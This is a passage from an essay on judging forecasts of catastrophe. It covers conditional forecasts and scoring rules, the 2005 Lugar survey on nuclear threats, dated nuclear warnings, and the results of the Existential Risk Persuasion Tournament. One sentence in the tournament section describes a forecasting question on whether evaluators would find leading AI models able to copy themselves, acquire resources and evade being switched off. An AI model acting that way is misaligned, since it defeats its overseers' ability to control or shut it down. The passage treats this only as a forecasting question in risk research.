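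The forecaster would also need to know f, and nobody knows how the world would respond to a published probability of nuclear war. The curve could even slope upward, if a warning increases the danger it describes.

Sometimes no accurate forecast is possible. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes a hypothetical government that orders social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large Covid-19 outbreak exceeds 50%. The outbreak is certain without distancing and impossible with it. Any forecast above 50% is therefore wrong because the true risk is zero, and any forecast of 50% or less is wrong because the true risk is 100%. The 1954 argument that an accurate forecast exists doesn't apply here, because the true risk drops suddenly when the forecast passes 50% instead of changing smoothly.

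### Judging "40% if ignored, 8% if heeded"

A conditional forecast avoids this difficulty by stating a probability for each specified circumstance. In the Covid-19 example, the forecaster can say "certain without distancing, impossible with it," and both statements remain true whatever the government does. Bison Futé makes much the same kind of forecast for traffic.

The forecaster in the earlier example can say "40% if ignored, 8% if heeded." If people heed her and no disaster follows, a grader scores the 8% and gives her a Brier score of 0.0064. Someone who meant the same thing but published only "40%" would get 0.16 for the same outcome. If people ignore her and the disaster still doesn't come, the grader scores the 40%, so she can't claim that she prevented it.

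A conditional forecast needs a carefully worded condition. Boeken and colleagues prove that, if we know only which things influence which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist only when the forecast has no effect on the outcome except through the stated condition. "If heeded" is too vague for this. Even "if the government passes a safety law" may fail, because the same warning could frighten companies into taking more care whether or not the law passes. The condition would then have to include what the companies do.

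A harder problem is that only one half of the forecast can ever be scored. If everyone heeds the warning, nobody observes what would have happened otherwise, so the forecaster could have said "99% if ignored" without hurting her score. She may even gain by exaggerating. Suppose the public acts only if she puts the probability of catastrophe without action above 50%. If she honestly says 40%, people do nothing, and her expected Brier score is 0.24. If she says 60%, they act, her expected score improves to about 0.07, and the false 60% is never scored.

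In that case the lie also makes people safer, but a lie can improve a forecaster's score without doing so. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example in which a decision-maker must choose between two actions, one with a 50% chance of success and the other with 25%. An honest adviser reports both figures, the decision-maker picks the better action, and the adviser's expected Brier score is 0.25. If the adviser falsely reports 20% for the better action, the decision-maker picks the worse one. The adviser's expected score improves to about 0.19, because an event with a 25% chance is easier to predict than a coin toss. The adviser's record would look faultless, because only the forecast for the chosen action can be checked, and that forecast was correct.

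They also prove that the problem is general. If nothing is known about how people will respond to the forecast, no ordinary scoring rule can guarantee that forecasters score best by reporting honestly, even for well-formed conditional forecasts. The only exceptions are rules that ignore the forecast or are otherwise too insensitive to be useful.

Boeken and colleagues offer two ways around this result, but neither suits catastrophes well. One is to reward the forecaster mainly for how well things turn out, with a small bonus for accuracy. This works if the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best under the forecast, but governments often don't. The other is to estimate how unpredictable the outcome was under each action and subtract that from the score, so that forecasters gain nothing by steering people toward an easily predicted outcome. This requires at least two observed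 outcomes for every action taken. These are available for traffic or weekly infections, but for a catastrophe that could happen only once, evaluators have to check the "if ignored" half with comparisons or models like those used for the Year 2000 problem and the ozone layer.

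## Expert forecasts of catastrophe that have come due

Some experts have attached dates to their warnings, and enough of those dates have passed to check what happened. The most useful case is the Lugar survey, whose ten-year estimate of a nuclear attack came up earlier. In late 2004 and early 2005, Richard Lugar, then chair of the US Senate's Foreign Relations Committee, sent 21 questions to 132 specialists in national security and the spread of weapons, and 85 replied. He published the results that June in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar 2005). The respondents included a former defence secretary, a former CIA director, and Joseph Rotblat, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for his work against nuclear weapons. Lugar left out serving officials of the Bush administration, recruited from both the right and the left, and sent surveys to several dozen experts abroad.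 He listed the respondents' names but did not say who gave which answer.

For a grader, the survey's great advantage is that everybody answered the same questions before anybody knew the outcome.

### Too many new nuclear states

Lugar asked how many countries without a working nuclear weapon would acquire one within 5, 10 and 20 years.

| Period | Came due | Median answer | Average answer | Actual number |
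|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | June 2010 | 2 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 10 years | June 2015 | 4 | 4.0 | 1 |
| 20 years | June 2025 | 6 | 7.5 | 1 |

The one new nuclear state was North Korea, which first tested a bomb in October 2006. It had announced in February 2005 that it had nuclear weapons, so the right answer was zero for any respondent who believed it was a nuclear power by then.

The five-year forecast was reasonable, but the longer ones were far too high. Of the 77 people who answered the ten-year question, 69 expected at least two new nuclear states, as did 60 of the 63 who answered the 20-year question. If countries had acquired the bomb independently of one another, at the rate implied by the median 20-year answer, the chance of at most one new nuclear state would have been only 1.7%.

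That calculation is a little harsh, because countries don't arm independently. One respondent expected Iran's programme to speed up similar efforts in Egypt, Syria, Saudi Arabia and Algeria, so a forecast of six new states may have depended largely on Iran. Other governments also acted to keep the number down. Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Iran faced sanctions, sabotage and, in June 2025, Israeli and American bombing. Adding Syria and Iran brings the count to three, still only half the median forecast, though anyone who expected a chain reaction would argue that Iran's neighbours would have followed.

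Earlier forecasts of this kind had also been too high. In 1985 the Federation of American Scientists, which campaigns on nuclear weapons, noted in its newsletter that as recently as 1960 people had feared there would be 50 to 70 nuclear powers. By its count there were five to seven.

### An attack forecast that is hard to refute

No nuclear attack had occurred by June 2015, when the survey's ten-year forecast came due. The forecast had a median of 20% and an average of 29.2%, so one decade without an attack is weak evidence against it and not enough to count it as another miss.

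Suppose someone thought the chance of an attack in a given decade was equally likely to be 20% or 1%. Ten years without an attack should raise their confidence in the lower figure to only 55%. It would take 14 such decades to reach odds of 20 to one in its favour.

Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, judge the respondents more harshly, calling the group's predictive ability poor. But one of their comparisons counts only answers of 0% as correct, which treats a probability as a yes-or-no prediction. Another of their calculations supports a milder verdict: when they treat the survey's answers as a prior and update it on the absence of an attack, the average falls only from 29.2% to 23.2%.

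The survey's other attack forecasts provide only limited evidence about the forecasters' accuracy. Over ten years, the median respondent gave a 20% chance of a major biological terrorist attack, 15% for a chemical one, and 40% for a "dirty bomb" that spreads radioactive material over a large part of a city. Booker and colleagues judge that none of these happened. If the survey's four dangers were independent, the medians would imply a 33% chance of avoiding them all. Lugar thought they weren't independent and put the combined risk at up to 70%, which leaves at least a 30% chance of avoiding them. Since the forecasts gave this outcome roughly a one-in-three chance, it doesn't count much against the forecasters.

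Some individuals did fail, including four respondents who said that a nuclear attack within ten years was certain and so receive a log score of minus infinity. Most people also did worse than the group. Scouras puts the standard deviation of the answers at about 26 percentage points, which implies an average individual Brier score of about 0.15. The group's average forecast scores 0.085, and its median scores 0.04.

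### What was wrong with the survey

Scouras criticizes how Lugar collected the answers. Nobody is an expert on everything that affects the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world, so even a group with wide combined expertise may consist of people who each know only part of the subject. Lugar didn't ask respondents for their assumptions, reasoning or uncertainty, and the survey didn't follow the best methods for limiting bias. Scouras adds that most respondents must have been wrong, since the true probability can lie in only one of the ranges on Lugar's chart. This goes a little too far, because people with different information can reasonably give different probabilities.

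The answers also cluster suspiciously between 50% and 59%. About 16% of respondents put the ten-year risk of a nuclear attack in that range, compared with about 1% in each of the ranges on either side. Many people say "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea. If that was true of all 13 people in the group, leaving them out would lower the average from 29% to about 25%.

Lugar also had a cause to promote. He had co-written the law that paid to secure and dismantle former Soviet weapons, and he chose experts "whose opinions I value and respect." Nearly four-fifths of them said their own country spent too little on stopping the spread of weapons, and nobody said it spent too much. A *Wall Street Journal* columnist who cited the survey suspected that arms experts naturally overstate the risk because it makes their expertise more valuable (quoted in an appendix to Baxter, Booker and Scouras, 2024).

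Lugar warned readers that the survey was not a scientific poll, but few took notice. Booker and colleagues found 119 documents that cite it, and only 14 criticise its methods or results. Fifty-one cite the estimated probability of a nuclear attack within ten years, while five cite the survey's clearest mistake, its forecast of how many new nuclear states there would be in 20 years.

A group of researchers asked Lugar's office for the individual answers with the names removed, but it refused on privacy grounds, so nobody can check whether the people who expected the most new nuclear states also gave the highest chances of an attack.

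### Four warnings with deadlines

Three individuals and a US commission on weapons of mass destruction have also given warnings with deadlines. The individuals were C. P. Snow, a British novelist and physicist; Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, in his book *Nuclear Terrorism*; and Richard Garwin, the physicist whose estimate came up earlier, in testimony to Congress. The commission gave its warning in its report *World at Risk*.

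| Who and when | What they said | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Snow, 1960 | If the arms race continued and accelerated, it was a "certainty" that nuclear bombs would go off "within, at the most, ten years" | 1970 |
| Allison, 2004 | "On the current path," a nuclear terrorist attack on America in the decade ahead was "more likely than not" | 2014 |
| Garwin, 2007 | Chance of a terrorist nuclear explosion in an American or European city: "in the next year, 20 percent in my estimation" | March 2008 |
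| US commission, 2008 | Unless the world acted "decisively and with great urgency," a terrorist attack with a weapon of mass destruction was "more likely than not" | End of 2013 |

Terrorists did not set off a nuclear bomb by any of these dates, and no country used one in war. Snow can't have meant test explosions, which were already common. But three of the four warnings came with a condition, and their defenders can argue about whether it was met.

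Snow's forecast is the hardest to defend. Mueller (2010) points out in *Atomic Obsession* that the arms control agreements of the 1960s did not reduce either side's nuclear capacity. Snow's defenders could cite the partial test ban of 1963, but the arms race plainly continued. Because he had called nuclear disaster a certainty, ten years without one are enough to refute him.

Allison can say that the path changed, because governments did a good deal after 2004 to secure or remove material that terrorists could use in a bomb. The commission would find that harder to argue, because by its own account the urgent action it wanted had not happened. In January 2010 it gave the US government an F for its readiness to respond quickly to a biological attack. Another weakness of its forecast is that "weapon of mass destruction" is a very broad term. The commission was thinking of germs and nuclear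 weapons, but in American criminal law the term also covers ordinary bombs, and in April 2013 federal prosecutors charged the surviving Boston Marathon bomber with using a weapon of mass destruction. A critic and a defender of the forecast could each choose the definition that suited them.

Garwin's forecast had no such condition, but it also faced the easiest test. *Dick & Matt on the P(Terror Farm)* (2007), a post by the arms control specialist Jeffrey Lewis on the blog Arms Control Wonk, reproduces the testimony. Garwin put the chance of an attack in the following year at 20% and added that it could be 10%, so he gave an 80–90% chance that there would be no attack. Lewis objected that a risk of 20% a year, if it continued, would make an attack almost 90% likely within ten years. He would have put the yearly risk at about a tenth of Garwin's figure.

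Lewis thought a model by Matthew Bunn, another Harvard specialist, was more plausible. In its main example, two terrorist groups are capable of building a bomb, and each has a 30% chance of trying to get the material in a given year, for an average of 0.6 attempts a year. Each attempt has a 20% chance of obtaining the material, a 40% chance of then producing a working weapon, and a 70% chance of then delivering it. Multiplying these three chances gives a 5.6% chance of success per attempt, or about 3.4% a year and 29% over ten years.

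This figure matches the Lugar survey's average, but Bunn's article cites the survey, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation. Allison also answered Lugar's questions and sat on the 2008 commission. Critics who count the survey, Allison's book and the commission's report as three failed warnings are counting some of the same people more than once, for warnings about much the same danger in overlapping years.

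### Mueller's case against the alarmists

John Mueller, a political scientist, thinks such failures show a habit of alarm that has lasted since Hiroshima. In the preface to *Atomic Obsession* he quotes Snow alongside many others. In 1974 a scientist predicted that a nuclear explosion would kill a lot of people "once every four or five years." In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, a leading theorist of international relations, said the world was moving towards a third world war that nothing could prevent. A director of the CIA had said that nuclear war would become "almost inevitable" once China had the bomb, which it tested in 1964. Mueller concludes that excessive fear of nuclear weapons has wasted enormous sums and led governments into harmful policies.

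Some of these forecasts were very bad. The 1974 scientist's estimate implies that there should have been at least ten deadly explosions by now, and that the chance of none was less than 1 in 30,000. Others are harder to mark wrong. Morgenthau gave no date. As a presidential candidate in 1960, John F. Kennedy said that there were indications that 10, 15 or 20 nations would have "a nuclear capacity" by 1964, which could mean the ability to build a bomb rather than a finished bomb. The preface also leaves out Snow's condition about the arms race, although Mueller includes it later in the book.

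Mueller's second argument rests on a count of articles on nuclear topics in an index of American magazines. There were more than 400 a year from 1961 to 1963, about 120 in 1967, and an average of 71 a year on nuclear and disarmament issues from 1972 to 1978. In 1983 there were 665. Yet the superpowers greatly enlarged their arsenals during the years when people stopped worrying. Fear followed political tension rather than the number of weapons, and Mueller takes this as a sign that fear had little to do with the real danger.

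But Mueller also argues that people, not weapons, cause wars. If he is right about that, political tension is a better guide to the danger than the size of the arsenals, and the public was worrying at roughly the right times.

### Collecting misses and collecting hits

We can't use Mueller's list to estimate how often experts are wrong, because he chose the forecasts for being wrong. Someone could also compile a list of the same experts' warnings that came true, and it would be equally useless as a measure of accuracy.

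Some nuclear experts weren't alarmed enough. In *How Long Until Armageddon?*, Gordin describes American attempts after 1945 to predict when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, told the Senate in November 1945 that the Soviets would probably need 15 to 20 years if they worked in complete secrecy. In 1948 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the project's laboratory at Los Alamos, thought they would not have a bomb "for a long time to come," and the CIA considered mid-1953 the most likely date. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

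People with more access to secret information tended to make worse forecasts of when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. Groves knew that his side controlled 97% of the world's known uranium, and he underestimated what Stalin could force an exhausted country to do. Few forecasters said whether they meant a working reactor, a first test or a stockpile. Many kept repeating "five years" as time passed.

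The same person can appear on both lists. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress in October 1945 that the Soviets might need six years, which was too long but much closer than Groves's guess. Szilard (1962) also wrote that the chances of getting through the next ten years without war were slim, and he was wrong. A fair grade for Szilard has to include both forecasts and any others he made.

### Memory and the forecaster's dilemma

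People don't remember their own forecasts accurately either. Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth tested this in *I Knew It Would Happen* (1975). Before President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow in 1972, they asked Israeli students to estimate the probability of various outcomes, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. After the visits, they asked the students to recall their estimates. Students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not.

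If a decade passes without the catastrophe, someone who warned of it may sincerely remember being only mildly worried, and a critic who once thought the danger quite real may remember dismissing it. Interviews about old forecasts are therefore poor evidence, and graders need the original words.

Selecting cases by their outcome distorts forecasters' grades even when the records are perfect. The forecaster's dilemma that Lerch and colleagues simulated favours people who always predict disaster, while Mueller's method has the opposite effect. In a simple example, five of 100 possible disasters happen by their deadlines, and three forecasters each assign their own fixed probability to every disaster.

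| Forecast | Brier score on the 5 disasters | Brier score on the 95 non-events | Brier score on all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Always 5% | 0.90 | 0.0025 | 0.0475 |
| Always 0% | 1.00 | 0 | 0.05 |

The well-calibrated forecaster comes first only when we score disasters and non-events together, and then only narrowly. The alarmist scores best on the disasters alone, and the person who denies all danger on the non-events. Under the log score, however, the well-calibrated forecaster's lead over the denier would be infinite.

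### Drawing a fairer sample

To avoid this problem, a grader should choose sources before knowing which forecasts they contain. The grader could take every issue of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* from 1950 to 2000, or every congressional hearing on nuclear terrorism, and extract all the statements that give an event and a deadline. The grader must also include reassuring forecasts. Scouras lists one from David Albright, a former weapons inspector, who in 2005 put the chance of nuclear terrorism within ten years at less than 1%. William Perry, a former defence secretary, had given even odds the year before. No nuclear terrorism occurred in the following decade, which favours Albright's forecast over Perry's by about two to one, but people who remember only failed warnings will forget Albright's forecast.

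The people who extract the statements should write down how each one will be judged, including what its key terms mean, before anybody looks up the outcome. They will already know the outcomes of famous events, so it helps to have two people work separately and to report how often they disagree. They should keep every conditional forecast, marking whether its condition was met, and every forecast whose deadline has not yet passed. Otherwise a study of warnings from the past 20 years would contain mostly short-range ones, and judging by the Lugar survey, the longer-range counts went wrong. The grader should group forecasts about the same event, so that 50 warnings about one bomb that never exploded don't count as 50 mistakes.

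Even this would miss forecasts that nobody published. Surveys partly solve that problem because they also record the answers of people who would never have written an alarming article, provided the organizers invite them.

### From security experts to existential-risk researchers

Security experts and existential-risk researchers both chose to study a danger. Michael Krepon, one of Lugar's respondents, looked back at the survey in Arms Control Wonk's *Experts Predict 2010 Will Be Terrible* (2009). With a few months left before the five-year forecasts came due, he noted that 2010 would have to be gruesome for them to prove accurate. To explain the pessimism, he quoted the political scientist Richard Betts, who said that the people interested in the question are "those inclined to be worried about it." That is probably just as true of people who study human extinction.

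The comparison is loose in other ways. Most of these forecasts concerned a single bomb in a single city, which would be horrific but far short of a global catastrophe. They covered about ten years and often gave probabilities of 20% to 50%. Existential-risk researchers usually give much lower probabilities over much longer periods, such as the AI experts' median of 3% for extinction by 2100. The record of people who said 50% for a decade can't show whether 3% for a century is too high. Lugar's respondents were also answering a senator's quick survey, with no reward for accuracy and no chance to argue with one another.

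The survey gives a reason for some extra doubt when people who study a danger predict how fast it will spread, but it doesn't justify a standard discount. A grader in 1945 who assumed that security experts always exaggerate would have lengthened Groves's estimate of 15 to 20 years, which was already far too long.

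## The short-run questions of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The XPT gave its participants the time, debate and rewards for accuracy that Lugar's respondents lacked. Its questions covered the next few years as well as 2100. The first results show almost no connection between how accurate participants were on the short-run questions and how worried they were about extinction. Short-run accuracy therefore gives graders little reason to favour either the more worried forecasters or the less worried ones.

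### Four months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. The experts worked on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats, climate change or long-run risk in general. The institute's research director, Ezra Karger, described the four stages in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). They ran from June to October 2022:

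1. Each person made forecasts alone.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, experts joined teams of experts, and everyone could revise.
3. The organisers merged the teams, so that the two groups had to deal with each other's arguments, and asked for revisions again.
4. Each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise a last time.

Participants also wrote more than five million words explaining their reasons, and their teammates voted on which comments deserved cash prizes. The organisers could not wait for the outcomes of questions about dates after 2030, so they rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say (intersubjective accuracy).

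Every participant had to answer the core questions about extinction and catastrophe, plus a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions. The institute now counts 172 questions in total. The economist Matt Clancy counted 59 in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), presumably because many questions asked about several dates.

### The disagreement they could not settle

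The XPT defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. It counted a fall in the world's population below 5,000 as extinction. These are the median estimates for 2100, with the AI and nuclear rows showing only the experts in that field:

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
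| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids | 0.004% | 0.004% |

The two groups agreed on the last row, where geology and astronomy provide a base rate. This suggests that experts don't simply give higher probabilities to every unlikely event.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after months of argument, neither side had materially changed the other's views. When Clancy used the tournament's forecasts to judge whether faster science is worth the added danger, his results depended heavily on which side's forecasts he used.

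Neither group was a fair sample. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that takes existential risk unusually seriously. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* noted that 51% of experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that three superforecasters declined to take part because they thought the experts were wrong, while some of the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks. He warned against assuming that the truth lies between the two medians.

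How a question is asked can also greatly affect the answers. In a separate survey of the public, people who answered in odds ("1 in so many") put the risk of extinction about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An institute employee thought the effect would be smaller among tournament participants, who were more used to probabilities or had already formed a view. The effect would have to be far smaller for an eightfold gap between 3% and 0.38% to mean what it appears to.

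### The first 38 results

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. They covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarises the scores.

Experts answering questions in their own field were almost exactly as accurate as superforecasters. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and this was not statistically significant. So neither the experts nor the superforecasters can cite their record so far as a reason to believe their forecasts for 2100.

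Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the 3rd percentile. Some of that gap may reflect effort, because XPT participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, while the public sample only answered a survey.

On average, individual participants did no better than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to move from the 50th percentile to the 84th. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

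This result counts against claims of special insight into the next two or three years, but it is weaker evidence about forecasts of catastrophes. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. A rule that always predicts "no change" would also have a perfect record on human extinction until extinction happened, so it would be no help in deciding whether to prepare.

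Taking the median also can't remove an error that nearly everyone shares, as happened on AI. It removes errors that point in different directions, such as when one person is too pessimistic and another is too optimistic.

### Too slow on AI, too fast on green technology

The largest surprises came from three AI benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached the Olympiad's gold-medal standard in July 2025.

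| What happened | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (comprehension of long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

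Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. The four results favour the experts by somewhere between about 2.5 to one and 65 to one. The higher figure treats the results as independent, in which case the experts' forecasts give all four together a chance of about 1 in 500, and the superforecasters' about 1 in 32,000. That overstates the experts' advantage, because anyone who expected fast progress in AI would have raised all four forecasts. The lower figure treats the results as a single surprise and compares the average of each group's four forecasts.

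*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier experiment that Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which AI experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on benchmarks including MATH.

On green technology, the errors went the other way.

| Measure in 2024 | Actual | Median superforecaster | Median expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kilogram | $7.50 | $4.50 | $3.50 |
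| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, in million tonnes a year | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.60 |

Both groups were too optimistic here, and the experts were further off. The experts' carbon-capture forecast was 60 times too high, and the superforecasters' was 32 times too high.

The experts' tendency to expect faster progress in their own technology than the superforecasters did would explain both sets of mistakes. The AI experts and the climate experts shared this tendency, though they were mostly different people. It made their forecasts more accurate when the technology advanced quickly and less accurate when it stalled. Betts saw a similar bias in arms experts, but here the bias was towards expecting progress. The near-tie in the overall scores may therefore partly reflect the mix of subjects. A tournament about AI alone would probably have favoured the experts, and one about green technology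 alone the superforecasters.

### How the choice of questions picks the winner

Organisers can also change the ranking without touching the subject, by changing how many unlikely events they ask about. Suppose an expert and a superforecaster give 8.6% and 2.3% to the Olympiad result, as the real groups did. They also answer a series of questions about disasters that never happen, to which the expert always gives 2% and the superforecaster always gives 0.5%. (The last two figures are invented.)

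Under the log score, the expert leads by ln(0.086/0.023), or 1.32, after the Olympiad question. Each disaster that fails to happen reduces that lead by ln(0.995/0.98), or about 0.015, so the superforecaster needs about 87 of them to catch up. Under the Brier score, the expert leads by 0.977² − 0.914², or 0.119. Each non-event reduces that lead by only 0.02² − 0.005², or 0.000375, so the superforecaster needs about 318.

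| Non-events in the tournament | Leader on total log score | Leader on total Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | Expert, by 0.76 | Expert, by 0.105 |
| 100 | Superforecaster, by 0.20 | Expert, by 0.082 |
| 400 | Superforecaster, by 4.76 | Superforecaster, by 0.031 |

With 100 non-events, the two scoring rules name different winners for the same forecasts.

If the 400 questions are independent, 400 outcomes without a catastrophe are evidence that 2% was too high, and the superforecaster deserves the lead. But it is easy to write questions that aren't independent. Asking whether each of the nine nuclear powers will use a weapon in each of the next ten years produces 90 questions, and a single decade without nuclear use would resolve all of them as "no".

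The date of scoring also matters. The hydrogen question asked about a fixed year, so it could expose forecasters who were too optimistic or too pessimistic. The Olympiad question asked *when* AI would win gold, and such a question can resolve early only if the event comes early. The XPT also asked when an AI system would have written three *New York Times* bestsellers. The median expert said 2038 and the median superforecaster 2050. If the true answer is 2070, nobody can give those forecasts a final score until then. Early grading of such questions will therefore tend to find forecasters whose dates were too late and miss those whose dates were too early.

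Publishing separate scores for each subject, and for fixed-date and open-date questions, would at least let readers see which choices produced the overall ranking.

### Why accuracy did not track worry

To test whether accurate forecasters held different views of the long run, the Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and compared their risk estimates for 2100. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Karger had predicted a "muddled" outcome in the 2024 interview, before anyone had the scores.

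There may be no link to find, because forecasting next year's benchmark scores and forecasting the end of the world are different skills. People who gave a high risk for AI also tended to give high risks for pandemics and nuclear war, so their forecasts seem to reflect a general view of how fragile the world is more than technical knowledge. Karger and colleagues add that strong believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future, and overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be. They suspect that participants looked more freely for evidence to confirm their views when they were in less danger of being proved wrong.

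This may be right, but the same pattern would appear if the worried group were correct. Karger pointed out in the interview that the early part of an exponential curve looks much like a flat line, so someone who expects explosive change in the 2040s could honestly make ordinary forecasts for 2024.

Thirty-eight questions may also be too few to measure anyone's skill. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) models tournaments and finds that even 100 questions do not reliably reveal who is more accurate in the long run. Suppose every event has a true probability of 50%, one forecaster always says 50%, and a rival is always ten percentage points off. The rival gets the better Brier score about 31% of the time over 38 questions, and about 14% of the time over 100.

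Luck of this kind weakens any correlation between forecasting scores and other beliefs. Suppose underlying skill has a correlation of −0.3 with fear of extinction, so that better forecasters worry somewhat less, but luck accounts for three-quarters of the variation in scores. The correlation in the data would then be about −0.15, which is roughly the smallest that can be distinguished from zero in a sample of 169 people. A moderate link in either direction could therefore have gone undetected, though a very strong one would probably have shown up, since scores on the same questions clearly separated participants from the public.

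The remaining explanation is that the tournament asked the wrong short-run questions. Morris, writing with the institute about its plans for a second tournament, observes that experts and superforecasters agreed on many of these questions but disagreed strongly about the risks the questions were meant to help predict. If worried and unworried forecasters both give an event a 30% chance, its outcome favours neither group, and adding more questions like it would not help. Karger likewise reported that the third of participants most worried about AI and the third least worried had very similar median short-run forecasts.

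To find better questions, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a follow-up project in which 22 people with opposed views of AI risk looked for questions resolving by 2030 that would change their minds. According to Karger, the worried group began at about 25% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 and the sceptics at about 0.1%, though the project's abstract gives 20% and 0.12%. The best question they found would be expected to close only about one percentage point of that gap.

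One of their questions was whether an independent body such as METR, which evaluates AI models, would conclude that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade being switched off. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance. They said such a finding would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%, but because they thought it so unlikely, they didn't expect the question to change their estimate.

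The worried group and the sceptics mostly agreed about how capable AI would become. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in at least 95% of economically important fields. The worried group gave a 40% chance to a set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. They disagreed mainly about how soon such outcomes might come, and a benchmark score in 2024 provides little evidence about that.

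The "wrong questions" explanation has the best support, because it has direct evidence that doesn't depend on how the 38 questions turned out. The other two may also be partly true. If the questions were the wrong ones, they could not have revealed a connection between short-run accuracy and long-run risk, so the near-zero correlation does not show that there is none.

The AI results complicate this slightly, since there the two groups did disagree and the more worried group came closer. That is some reason to take the experts more seriously on how fast AI will advance. It does much less for their estimate of extinction, as a survey of participants after the tournament shows. Hadshar, in an overview of the AI forecasts written with the institute, gives the median answers from those who replied:

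| AI-caused extinction by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| With no assumption about progress | 2% | 0.225% | 9 |
| If artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070 | 6% | 1% | 6 |

The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI that transforms the economy just as profoundly. Even if everyone knew AGI would arrive by 2070, the experts' estimate would still be six times the superforecasters'. Most of the disagreement is about what AGI would do and how people would respond.

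More recent estimates also suggest that beliefs about progress and danger are only loosely connected. In 2022 the XPT's AI experts gave a 0.35% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 and 5% by 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites newer expert estimates of 0.3% and 2%. The surveys had different participants and may have asked different questions, so the lower estimates don't prove that anyone changed their mind. But if faster progress made experts much more afraid, the newer estimates would probably be higher.

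### What 2030 can add

No new scoring of the XPT appears to have come out in 2026. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030 and covers global temperature, the cost of green hydrogen, solar and wind power, spending on computer research, employment in rich countries and the use of nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute wants to see whether people who did well over two years also do well over five to eight, and whether those people hold different views about extinction.

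The most revealing short-run question may be whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. A yes would favour the experts by nine to one, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to one. The question's weakness is that it depends on how one man uses a disputed term.

Other questions will separate the groups less. Experts and superforecasters both expected about two international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths each by 2030, so we can't use the actual number to judge which group understands pandemics better. The risk questions will also be nearly useless for comparing the groups unless a catastrophe happens. If there is no AI catastrophe by 2030, the superforecasters' forecast of 0.01% would score only slightly better than the experts' 0.35%.

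*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* proposes frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, which would produce many more scores than the XPT. AI forecasters could produce even more. According to Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), they now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, and a program can answer thousands of those. This could largely solve the problem of too few questions, but not the harder one, since Alexander notes that nobody yet knows how quickly AI forecasters get worse as questions become less traditional.

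## Scores that do not wait for the outcome

A forecast about 2100 can't be scored for decades, even if forecasters also answer more short-run questions. But organisers can measure within days how well someone predicts other forecasters' answers, and they can choose early questions whose answers ought to change the long-range forecast. A few researchers have also examined forecasts made at least 25 years ago.

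### Predicting other forecasters

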